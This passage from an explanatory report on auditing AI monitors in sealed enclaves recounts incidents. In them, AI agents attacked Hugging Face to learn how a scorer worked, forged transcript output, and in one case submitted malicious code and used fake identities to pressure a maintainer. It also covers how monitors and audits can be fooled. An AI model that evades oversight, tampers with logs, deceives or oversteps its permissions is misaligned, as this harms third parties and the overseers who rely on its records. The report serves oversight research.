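OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The outside researchers could therefore establish the sequence of events and part of the cause, but the public has to rely mostly on the companies to learn how far the breach extended, whether there were precedents and who knew. A fuller investigation, which METR had proposed, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

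Investigators could not question the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says so. It also admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites these restrictions as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an outside auditor should have.

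Even with these limits, the researchers could test whether they had the right evidence. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, so it invited the researchers back and gave them roughly 1,000 more. The researchers could then link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. If an enclave had read the first 285 transcripts and released one answer, nobody outside could have run this check, and the answer would have been based on transcripts that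 missed most of the relevant activity.

The transcripts also allowed METR to disagree with OpenAI about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes agents trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without attacking anyone. This matters for prevention because hiding answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that already have them.

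A second disagreement concerns the transcripts. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. They were all small and obvious, though METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both accounts can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. A reader could find out which by checking the records, but not from two conflicting verdicts alone.

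METR's experience shows the risk of investigating without direct access to the evidence. Its transcripts were so long, often millions of tokens each, that AI agents had to do most of the reading, and these agents made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers caught these errors by going back to the evidence, and they expect that others remain. If a similar model answered investigators' questions from inside an enclave, they would receive its mistakes without the transcripts they need to catch them.

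### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in OpenMined's 2024 trial under its earlier name, had a smaller incident the same month. It was testing whether agents could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network, and had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July an alarm detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

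Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

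AISI shut everything down within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge using automated scans and human experts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Because the agents were in a test, the transcripts raised the question of whether Mythos 5 believed its victims were simulated too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and reran the model. It often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the justifications it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026),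 telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A sincere mistake about the setting therefore cannot fully explain the attacks.

| Finding | Source | Could passes and fails have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| A test machine sent data out through Tor | Network alarm | Yes |
| Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | Review of every run | Only if a monitor had been looking for such actions |
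| An agent disguised its earlier activity after a challenge | Transcript | No |
| Later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them | Comparison of transcripts | No |
| Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated | Transcripts and replays | No |
| It attacked even where it acknowledged real harm | Replays with direct questions | No |

To run the replays, researchers needed the stored transcripts, a rebuilt environment and access to the same model, which METR did not have at OpenAI. A replay only samples what a model might do and cannot prove what caused one particular action in July, but it is much better evidence about cause than the original alarm. Because the transcripts survived, Anthropic could analyse the same events separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which draws on those nine runs.

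### Questions nobody foresaw

METR's researchers missed the forged transcripts in their first search for deception. They wrote a search for tampering only on their third visit, after following up some odd results. Few people designing a monitor in June would have thought to check for tampering.

A small example shows why a fixed question cannot make up for this later. Suppose batches of transcripts can differ in only three ways: whether an agent reached the internet, whether it contacted another agent, and whether it forged a record. There are then

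2³ = 8 possible batches

A yes-or-no question sorts these eight into a "yes" group and a "no" group, so the number of different questions is

2⁸ = 256

If the monitor checked only whether an agent reached the internet, investigators can use its result to answer that question, the opposite question, and two trivial ones whose answers are always "yes" and always "no". The other 252 questions remain open. For example, two batches can both pass when only one contains a forgery. Their logs are identical, so no later analysis of the logs can tell them apart.

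Three well-chosen questions would settle everything in this example. For real transcripts, designers would have to guess in advance which facts will matter, and incidents tend to involve facts they did not consider.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Someone designing a monitor on the same assumption would have had no reason to make it check whether the targets were real. Anthropic found the break-ins afterwards by scanning about 141,000 stored transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

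That scan had missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missing transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further incidents of similar severity. If the company had kept only the verdicts from January, the fourth break-in would probably still be unknown. Anthropic has since given METR eight weeks and access to staff and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, which is far more than METR had at OpenAI.

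Investigators can ask new questions about old evidence if a sealed log has preserved it, but not if the enclave erased everything, as in the double-blind tests. However, they cannot read a sealed log directly, and searches can miss things. METR ran 12 automated searches across its whole collection, and its search for forgeries missed the one by the agent that had founded the message board. The researchers discovered the omission because they had other ways to examine the material. With only a sealed log, they would have received a count of 96 and no sign that it was too low.

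### What private services record

Commercial services that run AI models in sealed environments keep much less than OpenAI or AISI did. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone and is designed to delete the user's data after answering. It has no general-purpose logging, and engineers cannot log in to a running machine to inspect it. Only log entries and measurements of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the machine. Google's Private AI Compute also discards the contents of a request after answering it and collects usage statistics only in aggregate. WhatsApp's Private Processing keeps no messages after a session and filters its logs so that only approved lines, such as error reports, can leave.

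Ordinary debugging tools let an engineer pause a program and read its memory, which an enclave is designed to prevent. Debugging and tracing are therefore disabled inside the enclave, according to the paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. If a model gives a harmful answer there, engineers may be able to see that a request arrived, how long it took and whether the software crashed, but they cannot step through the program to see what happened.

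Such a service would make it easier than most to identify the model involved in an incident. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it. With stored attestations that covered the model, investigators could identify it, obtain the same version and try to reproduce the behaviour, as AISI did. They would still lack the input. A WhatsApp user who received bad advice can supply it, because the messages are still on their phone, but a user who asked for help with an attack has good reason to delete them.

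### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Its most specific requirements are for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For these systems, the log must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A face recognition system that recorded only "match" or "no match" would break this rule.

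Article 12's wording is more general for other high-risk systems, so a provider could argue that a dated verdict is a recorded event. The argument is weak, because nobody could use a list of passes to identify a risk that the monitor missed. A sealed log of the underlying events would fit the article much better, since the article does not require that everyone be able to read the log.

Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use one. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and a provider that stores encrypted records it cannot open might dispute whether it controls them. The six-month minimum can also run out before an incident is discovered, as Anthropic found its January break-in in August.

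Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property, to the authorities and then investigate it. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and sooner for deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A log of only pass or fail verdicts could help date the incident but could not support the required investigation.

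Most of these duties do not apply yet. They too have been postponed, to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's internal model anyway.

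California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. As Goyal and colleagues point out, the definition centres narrowly on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the breach of Hugging Face did not trigger a report.

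SB 53 requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description of what happened, but it does not require developers to keep transcripts. A developer with only a log of verdicts could supply little beyond the date. The developer might also delay its report, because the Californian and European deadlines both start when a company learns of an incident. If its sealed monitor reported only "fail", the company could argue that it had learned of an alarm, not an incident.

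## How can a monitor improve if nobody sees its mistakes?

Developers usually improve a classifier by reading the cases it got wrong. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists six routine tasks that depend on looking at data, including debugging mistakes, labelling examples and finding groups that the training data left out. The developers of a sealed monitor can't do any of this with customers' conversations. Their only regular feedback is how many conversations passed and how many failed.

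### One equation with three unknowns

Every fail is either correct or a false positive, so the share of conversations that a monitor fails is

r = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of conversations that involve misuse (the prevalence), s is the share of misuse the monitor catches (its sensitivity), and f is the share of acceptable conversations it wrongly fails (its false-positive rate). The provider knows only r, so it cannot work out p, s and f from this one equation.

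In the earlier example, a monitor marked about 10,095 of 10 million conversations as failing, nearly all of them by mistake. Very different situations would produce the same count.

| Situation | Misuse | Caught | Missed | Wrongly failed | Total fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many false alarms | 100 | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 | about 10,095 |
| No false alarms | about 10,600 | about 10,095 | about 530 | 0 | about 10,095 |
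| Weak monitor | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | about 9,995 | about 10,095 |

The monitor catches 95% of misuse in the top two rows and only 10% in the last. If most fails are false alarms, the developers should make the monitor more cautious about failing people. If there are no false alarms, the provider has a serious misuse problem and should hire investigators. If the monitor is weak, it needs retraining to recognise more misuse. The verdict counts don't show which of these steps the provider should take, and collecting more counts under the same conditions only produces the same equation again.

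A count of zero failures can also mislead. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and the AI judge that checked its work. In one set of 100 conversations, the automatic quality gate failed none, while human reviewers found 23 defects. The judge had often noticed such problems, and it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had no category for mishandled shopping carts or order confirmations, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about these problems under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate anyway, because its programmers had connected it only to crashes and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues found all this by reading transcripts and notes, whereas a developer who received only the gate's verdicts would have seen no failures.

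### Selective labels

Appeals supply some of the missing information, but only about cases the monitor failed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which cases anyone learns the truth about. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a lender that wants to test an AI system on its old loan applications. If the system rejects someone the loan officers approved, the lender can check whether that person repaid, but if it approves someone they rejected, there is no repayment record because there was no loan.

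A sealed monitor has the same problem in reverse, because the provider may learn the truth about conversations that failed but not about those that passed. Developers can use past appeals to check whether a more lenient monitor would have spared innocent customers. But a stricter monitor will fail conversations that used to pass, and developers have no way to tell whether those new failures are correct.

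Without further assumptions, D’Amour explains, an evaluator in this position can often calculate only an upper and a lower limit on performance. The gap between them grows with the number of unobserved cases, which for the monitor is almost everything. Even if appeals identified every false positive, the 95 correct fails could be all of the misuse or a tiny part of it. The monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere between 100% and

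95 ÷ (95 + 9,989,905) ≈ 0.001%

Statistical corrections need some data on the kinds of cases that usually go unobserved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates by assuming, among other things, that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Here, the cases a monitor passes have no chance of being observed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail on this problem, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker knew.

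Selective labels also affect what a monitor learns. Successful appeals give developers examples of conversations the monitor wrongly failed, but developers get no examples of conversations it wrongly passed. If they used only successful appeals to retrain the more sensitive monitor that Rinberg suggests, it would become steadily more lenient.

### Checking passes at random

A person could look for missed misuse by reading a random sample of the passes, if the customers agreed. If the reviewer reads n passes and finds no misuse, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. This is because, if misuse occurs at rate m, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/m. Drug regulators use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring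 the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The monitor in the example missed five cases in 10 million conversations. To show that it misses no more than that, the reviewer would have to read

3 ÷ (5 ÷ 10,000,000) = 6,000,000

passes without finding a single miss. At ten minutes each, this would take a million hours, and it would expose millions of innocent conversations to a human reader. A clean review of 10,000 passes is more realistic, but the monitor could still be missing up to 3,000 cases in every 10 million.

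Reviewers can learn more from a small sample if they focus on cases the monitor was unsure about. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used an AI model to search police crash reports for documented pregnancies. Reviewers concentrated on the reports about which the model was least certain, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection. This let them estimate the model's error rates from only 174 reports. An enclave that kept the monitor's scores could select borderline passes in the same way. But this would help little with misuse that the monitor confidently passed. If such a case had a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection, reviewers would probably never see it, and if they did, the weighting would count it as 100,000 cases.

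### Changes that go unnoticed

Even a thorough review describes the monitor only at the time of the review. Its performance can drift as people adopt new code words, switch languages or find new uses for the model. The provider may also replace the model. If it replaces a chatbot with an agent that runs long sequences of laboratory software, the monitor will have to classify material unlike anything its developers tested. Rinberg trusts the monitor to classify faithfully only "within distribution", meaning on material similar to what it has already handled well.

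The number of fails can stay the same while this happens. Suppose misuse doubles from 100 cases to 200 and the monitor's sensitivity halves from 95% to 47.5%. It still catches 95 cases and wrongly fails about 10,000 conversations, so the provider sees no difference, but missed cases have risen from 5 to 105.

The monitor could also fail completely without anyone noticing. If it stopped detecting misuse altogether, the count would fall from about 10,095 to 10,000. The number of false positives would typically vary by about 100 from one batch to the next by chance alone, so a drop of 95 would not stand out.

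A large change in the number of fails is at least a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Fails might double because misuse increased, or because several customers started antidote research.

### Test sets and planted cases

Developers can test a monitor on conversations they wrote. They send the enclave questions about weapons and harmless questions that look similar, then compare the verdicts with the right answers. Since the developers wrote the text, the enclave can return a score and a full explanation for each conversation without revealing anything about a customer, provided it processes the tests separately from customer conversations.

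Planting test cases among real conversations reduces how much explanation the enclave can safely release, but it checks the whole path from conversation to verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' ordering system, a few planted mistakes would have shown that the gate ignored the judge's output. Repeating the same cases every week would also detect some kinds of drift. A corrected monitor has a new hash that both parties must approve, so they could compare the old and new versions on the same cases before signing.

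Planted cases are efficient because developers know where the misuse is and don't have to search through six million passes to find it. If a monitor catches all 300 planted questions of one kind, the rule of three puts its miss rate for similar questions below 1%, with 95% confidence.

The tests also provide estimates of s and f, which the provider can use to solve for prevalence:

p = (r − f) ÷ (s − f)

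Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) applies it to Covid antibody surveys, using separate studies to measure the test's errors.

When misuse is rare, however, a tiny error in f can change the answer greatly. In the example, the formula gives 100 cases of misuse with the correct false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 1,150 with 0.09%, and a negative number with 0.101%. *Counting the Uncounted* warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected figure becomes meaningless unless the classifier makes almost no false positives. Misuse in this example is a hundred times rarer than that.

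Measuring f to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take about 380,000 labelled acceptable conversations, and the estimated number of misuse cases could still range from zero to more than 1,000. For a monitor that never fails anything, like the ordering system's gate, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

The correction also assumes that a monitor makes errors at the same rate on real conversations as on test ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments, applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges this limitation. The assumption is riskier for misuse, because a chemist hiding a weapons project will not write like the author of a test set, and planted cases test a monitor only on the misuse its developers thought of.

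### Comparing two monitors

A second monitor could read the same conversations inside the enclave, which would release only how often the two disagreed. This needs no labels, and a sudden rise in disagreement would suggest that one monitor had started to handle some conversations differently. The rate would not show which monitor was right, or how often both were wrong.

Releasing the complete comparison would not solve this. Each conversation has four possible results: both monitors fail it, only monitor A does, only monitor B does, or neither does. The four counts add up to a known total, so they supply three independent quantities, while the disagreement rate alone supplies one. But there are five unknowns, as *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* points out for medical tests: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each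 test.

Epidemiologists can sometimes get around this with the Hui–Walter method, which uses two tests on two populations with different prevalences. If each test's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six measured quantities and six unknowns. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples would measure the 70% sensitivity of a tuberculosis test for cattle to within about five percentage points. At the misuse rate in the example, 50,000 conversations would probably contain no misuse.

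The basic method also requires the two tests to make their mistakes independently. According to *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, medical tests that work in similar ways often don't, and two language models trained on similar text may not either. If both monitors miss the same five cases, they agree on all five, so the disagreement rate is misleadingly low.

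A customer might let a reviewer read only the conversations on which the monitors disagree. That would help developers understand particular errors, but might not show which monitor is better. Simple accuracy is a poor measure for rare misuse, since a monitor that passed everything in the example would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the one that caught 95 cases. Evaluators therefore often use the F1 score, which ignores correct passes:

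F1 = 2 × misuse caught ÷ (total misuse + total fails)

*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is easy to adapt to monitors. Four of ten conversations involve misuse. Monitors A and B both fail three of the ten and both pass four. A alone fails the remaining three, and a reviewer finds that one of them is misuse. Which monitor has the higher F1 score depends on how the other three cases of misuse are split between the conversations both monitors failed and those both passed.

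| Location of the other three cases | A's F1 | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Among conversations both failed | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Among conversations both passed | 0.20 | 0 |

Reviewing the disagreements first is still useful. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tried it on 3,200 pairs of classifiers, for tasks that included detecting malware. They labelled every disagreement and then some of the agreements, which let them choose a classifier whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's. This took about 75 labels on average instead of 500. The guarantee covers only the batch they tested, so it doesn't protect against drift.

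### Samples from people who consent

Some users will let developers use their conversations. For a 2026 study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only consumers who had opted in to having their data used to improve its models. Developers who can read samples like this will find common false positives, because ordinary users write the résumés, code and stories that a monitor wrongly flags.

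They are much less likely to find deliberate misuse. Someone planning a weapon has no reason to volunteer, and a drug company that paid for secrecy probably won't volunteer.

Even a large sample contains few examples of a rare problem. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election policies. That is about five conversations at most, too few to measure how reliably a monitor catches such requests.

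### Clio and the groups it found

Anthropic tried another approach in 2024, analysing conversations in groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reports how people use Claude without employees having to read their conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each group, and a final check removes any group that still contains private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

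Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for errors in the classifiers that flagged harmful conversations. They took a random sample of conversations and had Claude rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the exceptions pointed to possible mistakes.

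Some groups of conversations had many flags but low ratings. The classifiers mistook requests for résumé help for attempts to track people, perhaps because résumés contain so many personal details. They also flagged the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy role-playing game. Other groups had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group involving "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

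This found misuse that had passed, which appeals cannot do. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth, so any mistake that Claude shared with the classifiers would have stayed hidden. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that something is absent.

Clio's safety work also relied on more access than a sealed monitor would give. For that work, Anthropic switched off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic left out some conversations, including those of customers with zero data retention, like the drug company.

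Developers can act on a topic without using the conversations behind it. Willison quotes an Anthropic employee explaining that, to make Claude refuse fewer harmless requests, the company looked at the topics Clio found, then hired people to write new examples and generated others artificially. The developers of a sealed monitor could do the same if they learned that it often gave antidote research a fail.

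Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders choose some of the questions. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research teams designed their own studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the teams analysed the aggregate results. Employees first checked every group in those results by hand, and an outside privacy audit found no violations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that the audit is enough to show the system protects privacy, because they extracted medical details from synthetic conversations in their own copy of it.

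### Debugging data that nobody may view

Researchers had already tried to debug AI systems under a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Clio lacks. Augenstein and colleagues worked on federated learning, in which phones train a shared model and send back only updates, so engineers never see the users' data. The researchers trained a second model to produce artificial examples that resembled the hidden data. Differential privacy limited how much these examples could reveal about any one person.

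They tested the idea by planting two bugs. In the first test, software for a phone keyboard wrongly joined the first two words of 10% of sentences. Engineers would notice a jump in unknown words but couldn't look at those words to find out why. Before the bug, the second model's most likely unknown words were programming terms such as "regex". With the bug, they included "i have" and "i am", and the spaces inside them showed that the software was joining separate words.

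The other test concerned a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. An update inverted light and dark in the images on half the phones. Customers' corrections would show that something was wrong, but not what. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on data from users for whom the app worked well and another on data from users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the two sets of artificial images made the inversion obvious.

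The privacy evidence is weaker than the debugging evidence. The image test simulated only 3,400 users and gave them practically no privacy, with an ε of about 10 million. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that a service with two million users could bring ε below 2.4 with images of similar quality, but they didn't run it at that scale. Both bugs were also widespread, and the researchers list problems that affect only a small amount of data as a challenge for future work. Monitors add a further difficulty because nobody corrects a wrongful pass the way bank customers correct a misread cheque.

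More recent systems apply differential privacy to chatbot conversations and produce topics instead of artificial examples. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first such system for summarising conversations. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor from Google that performed better than Urania under strict privacy settings. An AI model extracts keywords from each conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts and discards the rare ones. Another model organises the remaining keywords into topics. If no keywords remain, that model proposes topics from general knowledge, so a plausible list of topics doesn't show that anybody discussed them.

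Calliope can report roughly how many conversations belong to each topic, but not which ones. A similar system inside an enclave could analyse the fails that customers had successfully appealed and report that many concerned antidotes. If it analysed the passes, the five missed cases would almost certainly be too few for their distinctive keywords to appear in its report.

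## Can outsiders audit a system that shows them only results?

If a provider's own developers can't see their monitor's mistakes, an outside auditor might find them. Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the drug company's provider, which produces a valid attestation and six months of passes. Before relying on those passes, the auditor has to accept that the agreed code ran, that it measures the right thing, and that nothing relevant happened outside it.

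| Claim | What supports it | How a pass could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed code ran | Attestation | Someone changed a setting that the measurement didn't cover |
| The code measures the right thing | Tests on known cases, and a look inside the model | The monitor ran as agreed but didn't recognise the weapons work |
| Nothing relevant happened elsewhere | A view of the whole organisation | Some conversations never reached the enclave |

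Attestation supports only the claim that the agreed code ran, and even for that claim the auditor needs more than the hash. The hash identifies the compiled program, but people review source code, so the auditor also needs evidence that the program was compiled from that source, as Gloria Z points out. Ideally the build is reproducible, meaning anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. Otherwise the auditor can rely on a trusted build service's signed statement of what it compiled. In the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, Trask and colleagues had to accept an operating system that outsiders could not rebuild.

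### The completeness problem

Rinberg distinguishes a positive commitment, which is proof that a claimed activity is happening, from a negative commitment, or completeness, which is proof that nothing else is going on. An enclave is good at proving positive commitments. Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the provider trains its models on customers' conversations. An enclave connected to the training system could correctly output "no" for that system every week while another team trained on the same conversations in a different data centre. Better cryptography would not help, because a proof can cover only the data that somebody supplied.

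An auditor can sometimes detect missing records by comparing them with an independent total. If the provider's invoices cover a million conversations and the enclave received 940,000, the auditor knows that 60,000 are missing without reading any of them. Gloria Z suggests similar checks for computing work. A data centre's power use and network traffic differ between training a model and running one, so an inspector could compare them with the work the company declared. An inspector could also give a chip a calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its fast memory.

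Another of these checks is to pick declared jobs at random and run them again. If 1% of the declarations were false, 300 checks would very probably find at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But an inspector who samples from the declarations can never pick an undeclared job. Rerunning jobs tests whether the declarations are accurate, but only the physical measurements provide any evidence of whether they are complete.

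A reader of Rinberg's LessWrong post objected that parties who submit their own data can too easily tamper with it, and suggested letting the enclave query the data centre directly. This would make tampering harder, but someone would still have to decide which systems to connect, and would need to know which systems exist.

This is why Rinberg has a human evaluator set up the checks and return periodically to make sure they still cover the systems in real use. As a precedent, Rinberg notes that METR has already placed a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, inside Anthropic. METR also sends AI companies questionnaires, but a visitor can ask about things the questionnaire's writers didn't think of, and doesn't have to trust whoever filled it in.

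A cleverer model in the enclave could not do this job. For example, it might need to work out how a lab's scheduling software divides up computing power but lack the information to do so. Rinberg calls this an "access problem" rather than an "intelligence problem".

The evidence that nothing else is going on therefore comes from the evaluator, not the enclave. If the evaluator comes every six months, a company could move the forbidden work elsewhere the day after a visit and have almost six months before anyone looked. Unannounced visits would make this riskier for the company. Evaluators who work this closely with a company are also less independent. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with extensive access to a larger number of outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

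### How much access changes what auditors find

To judge whether a model does what its owner claims, an auditor may need to see more than the model's answers. In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much more. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's work, and varied three resources: access (how far into the audited model the probe could reach), data (how many questions and answers it had to work with) and computing power (represented by the probe's size).

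At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Higher levels gave the probe activations, the numbers a model computes between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. The researchers ran each combination of resources 64 times on each of three tasks.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
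|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Cuts it by 4 to 10 points with larger probes |
| Spot a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises detection from chance to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 questions per model |
| Spot a lie | Four language models | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |

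The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. An auditor can measure it from the model's outputs alone, but needs many of them. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other. With 100 yes-or-no answers, split evenly between the groups, the auditor's estimate of the 15-point gap would typically be off by about 10 points. With 10,000, the error would shrink to about 1 point. A regulator that cares about this kind of fairness could reasonably give up access to the model's internals in exchange for more queries.

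The results were different for swapped answers, where a dishonest developer receives a question and reports the model's response to a different one. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar question for which the model was about equally confident of the opposite answer. They scored detection from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which means the probe always ranks a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

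A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of questions, because a "yes" doesn't reveal which question produced it. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the question that later layers discard.

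An enclave could prevent this fraud without revealing any internals by signing each answer together with a hash of the question. The enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues designed already sign answers to prove which model gave them. So the result is a strong reason not to accept bare answers from a developer's own servers, but a weaker reason when the answers come from an attested enclave.

For the third task, the researchers used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told the model either to be honest or to deceive, and users then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

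Nearly all the benefit came from the first hidden layer that the probe could see. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. But the benefit of access depended on the model. Probes that read only the text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so full access added 0.08, compared with 0.21 on Mistral. A regulator that tested its access rules on one model could therefore choose the wrong rules for another.

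The probes also learned less about lying than these scores suggest, so an auditor with full access may still look for the wrong signal. The researchers tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something after the user had revealed a harmful purpose. With full access and as much data as possible, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For one kind, in which a model changes its usual answer under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance, and access to hidden layers made detection slightly worse.

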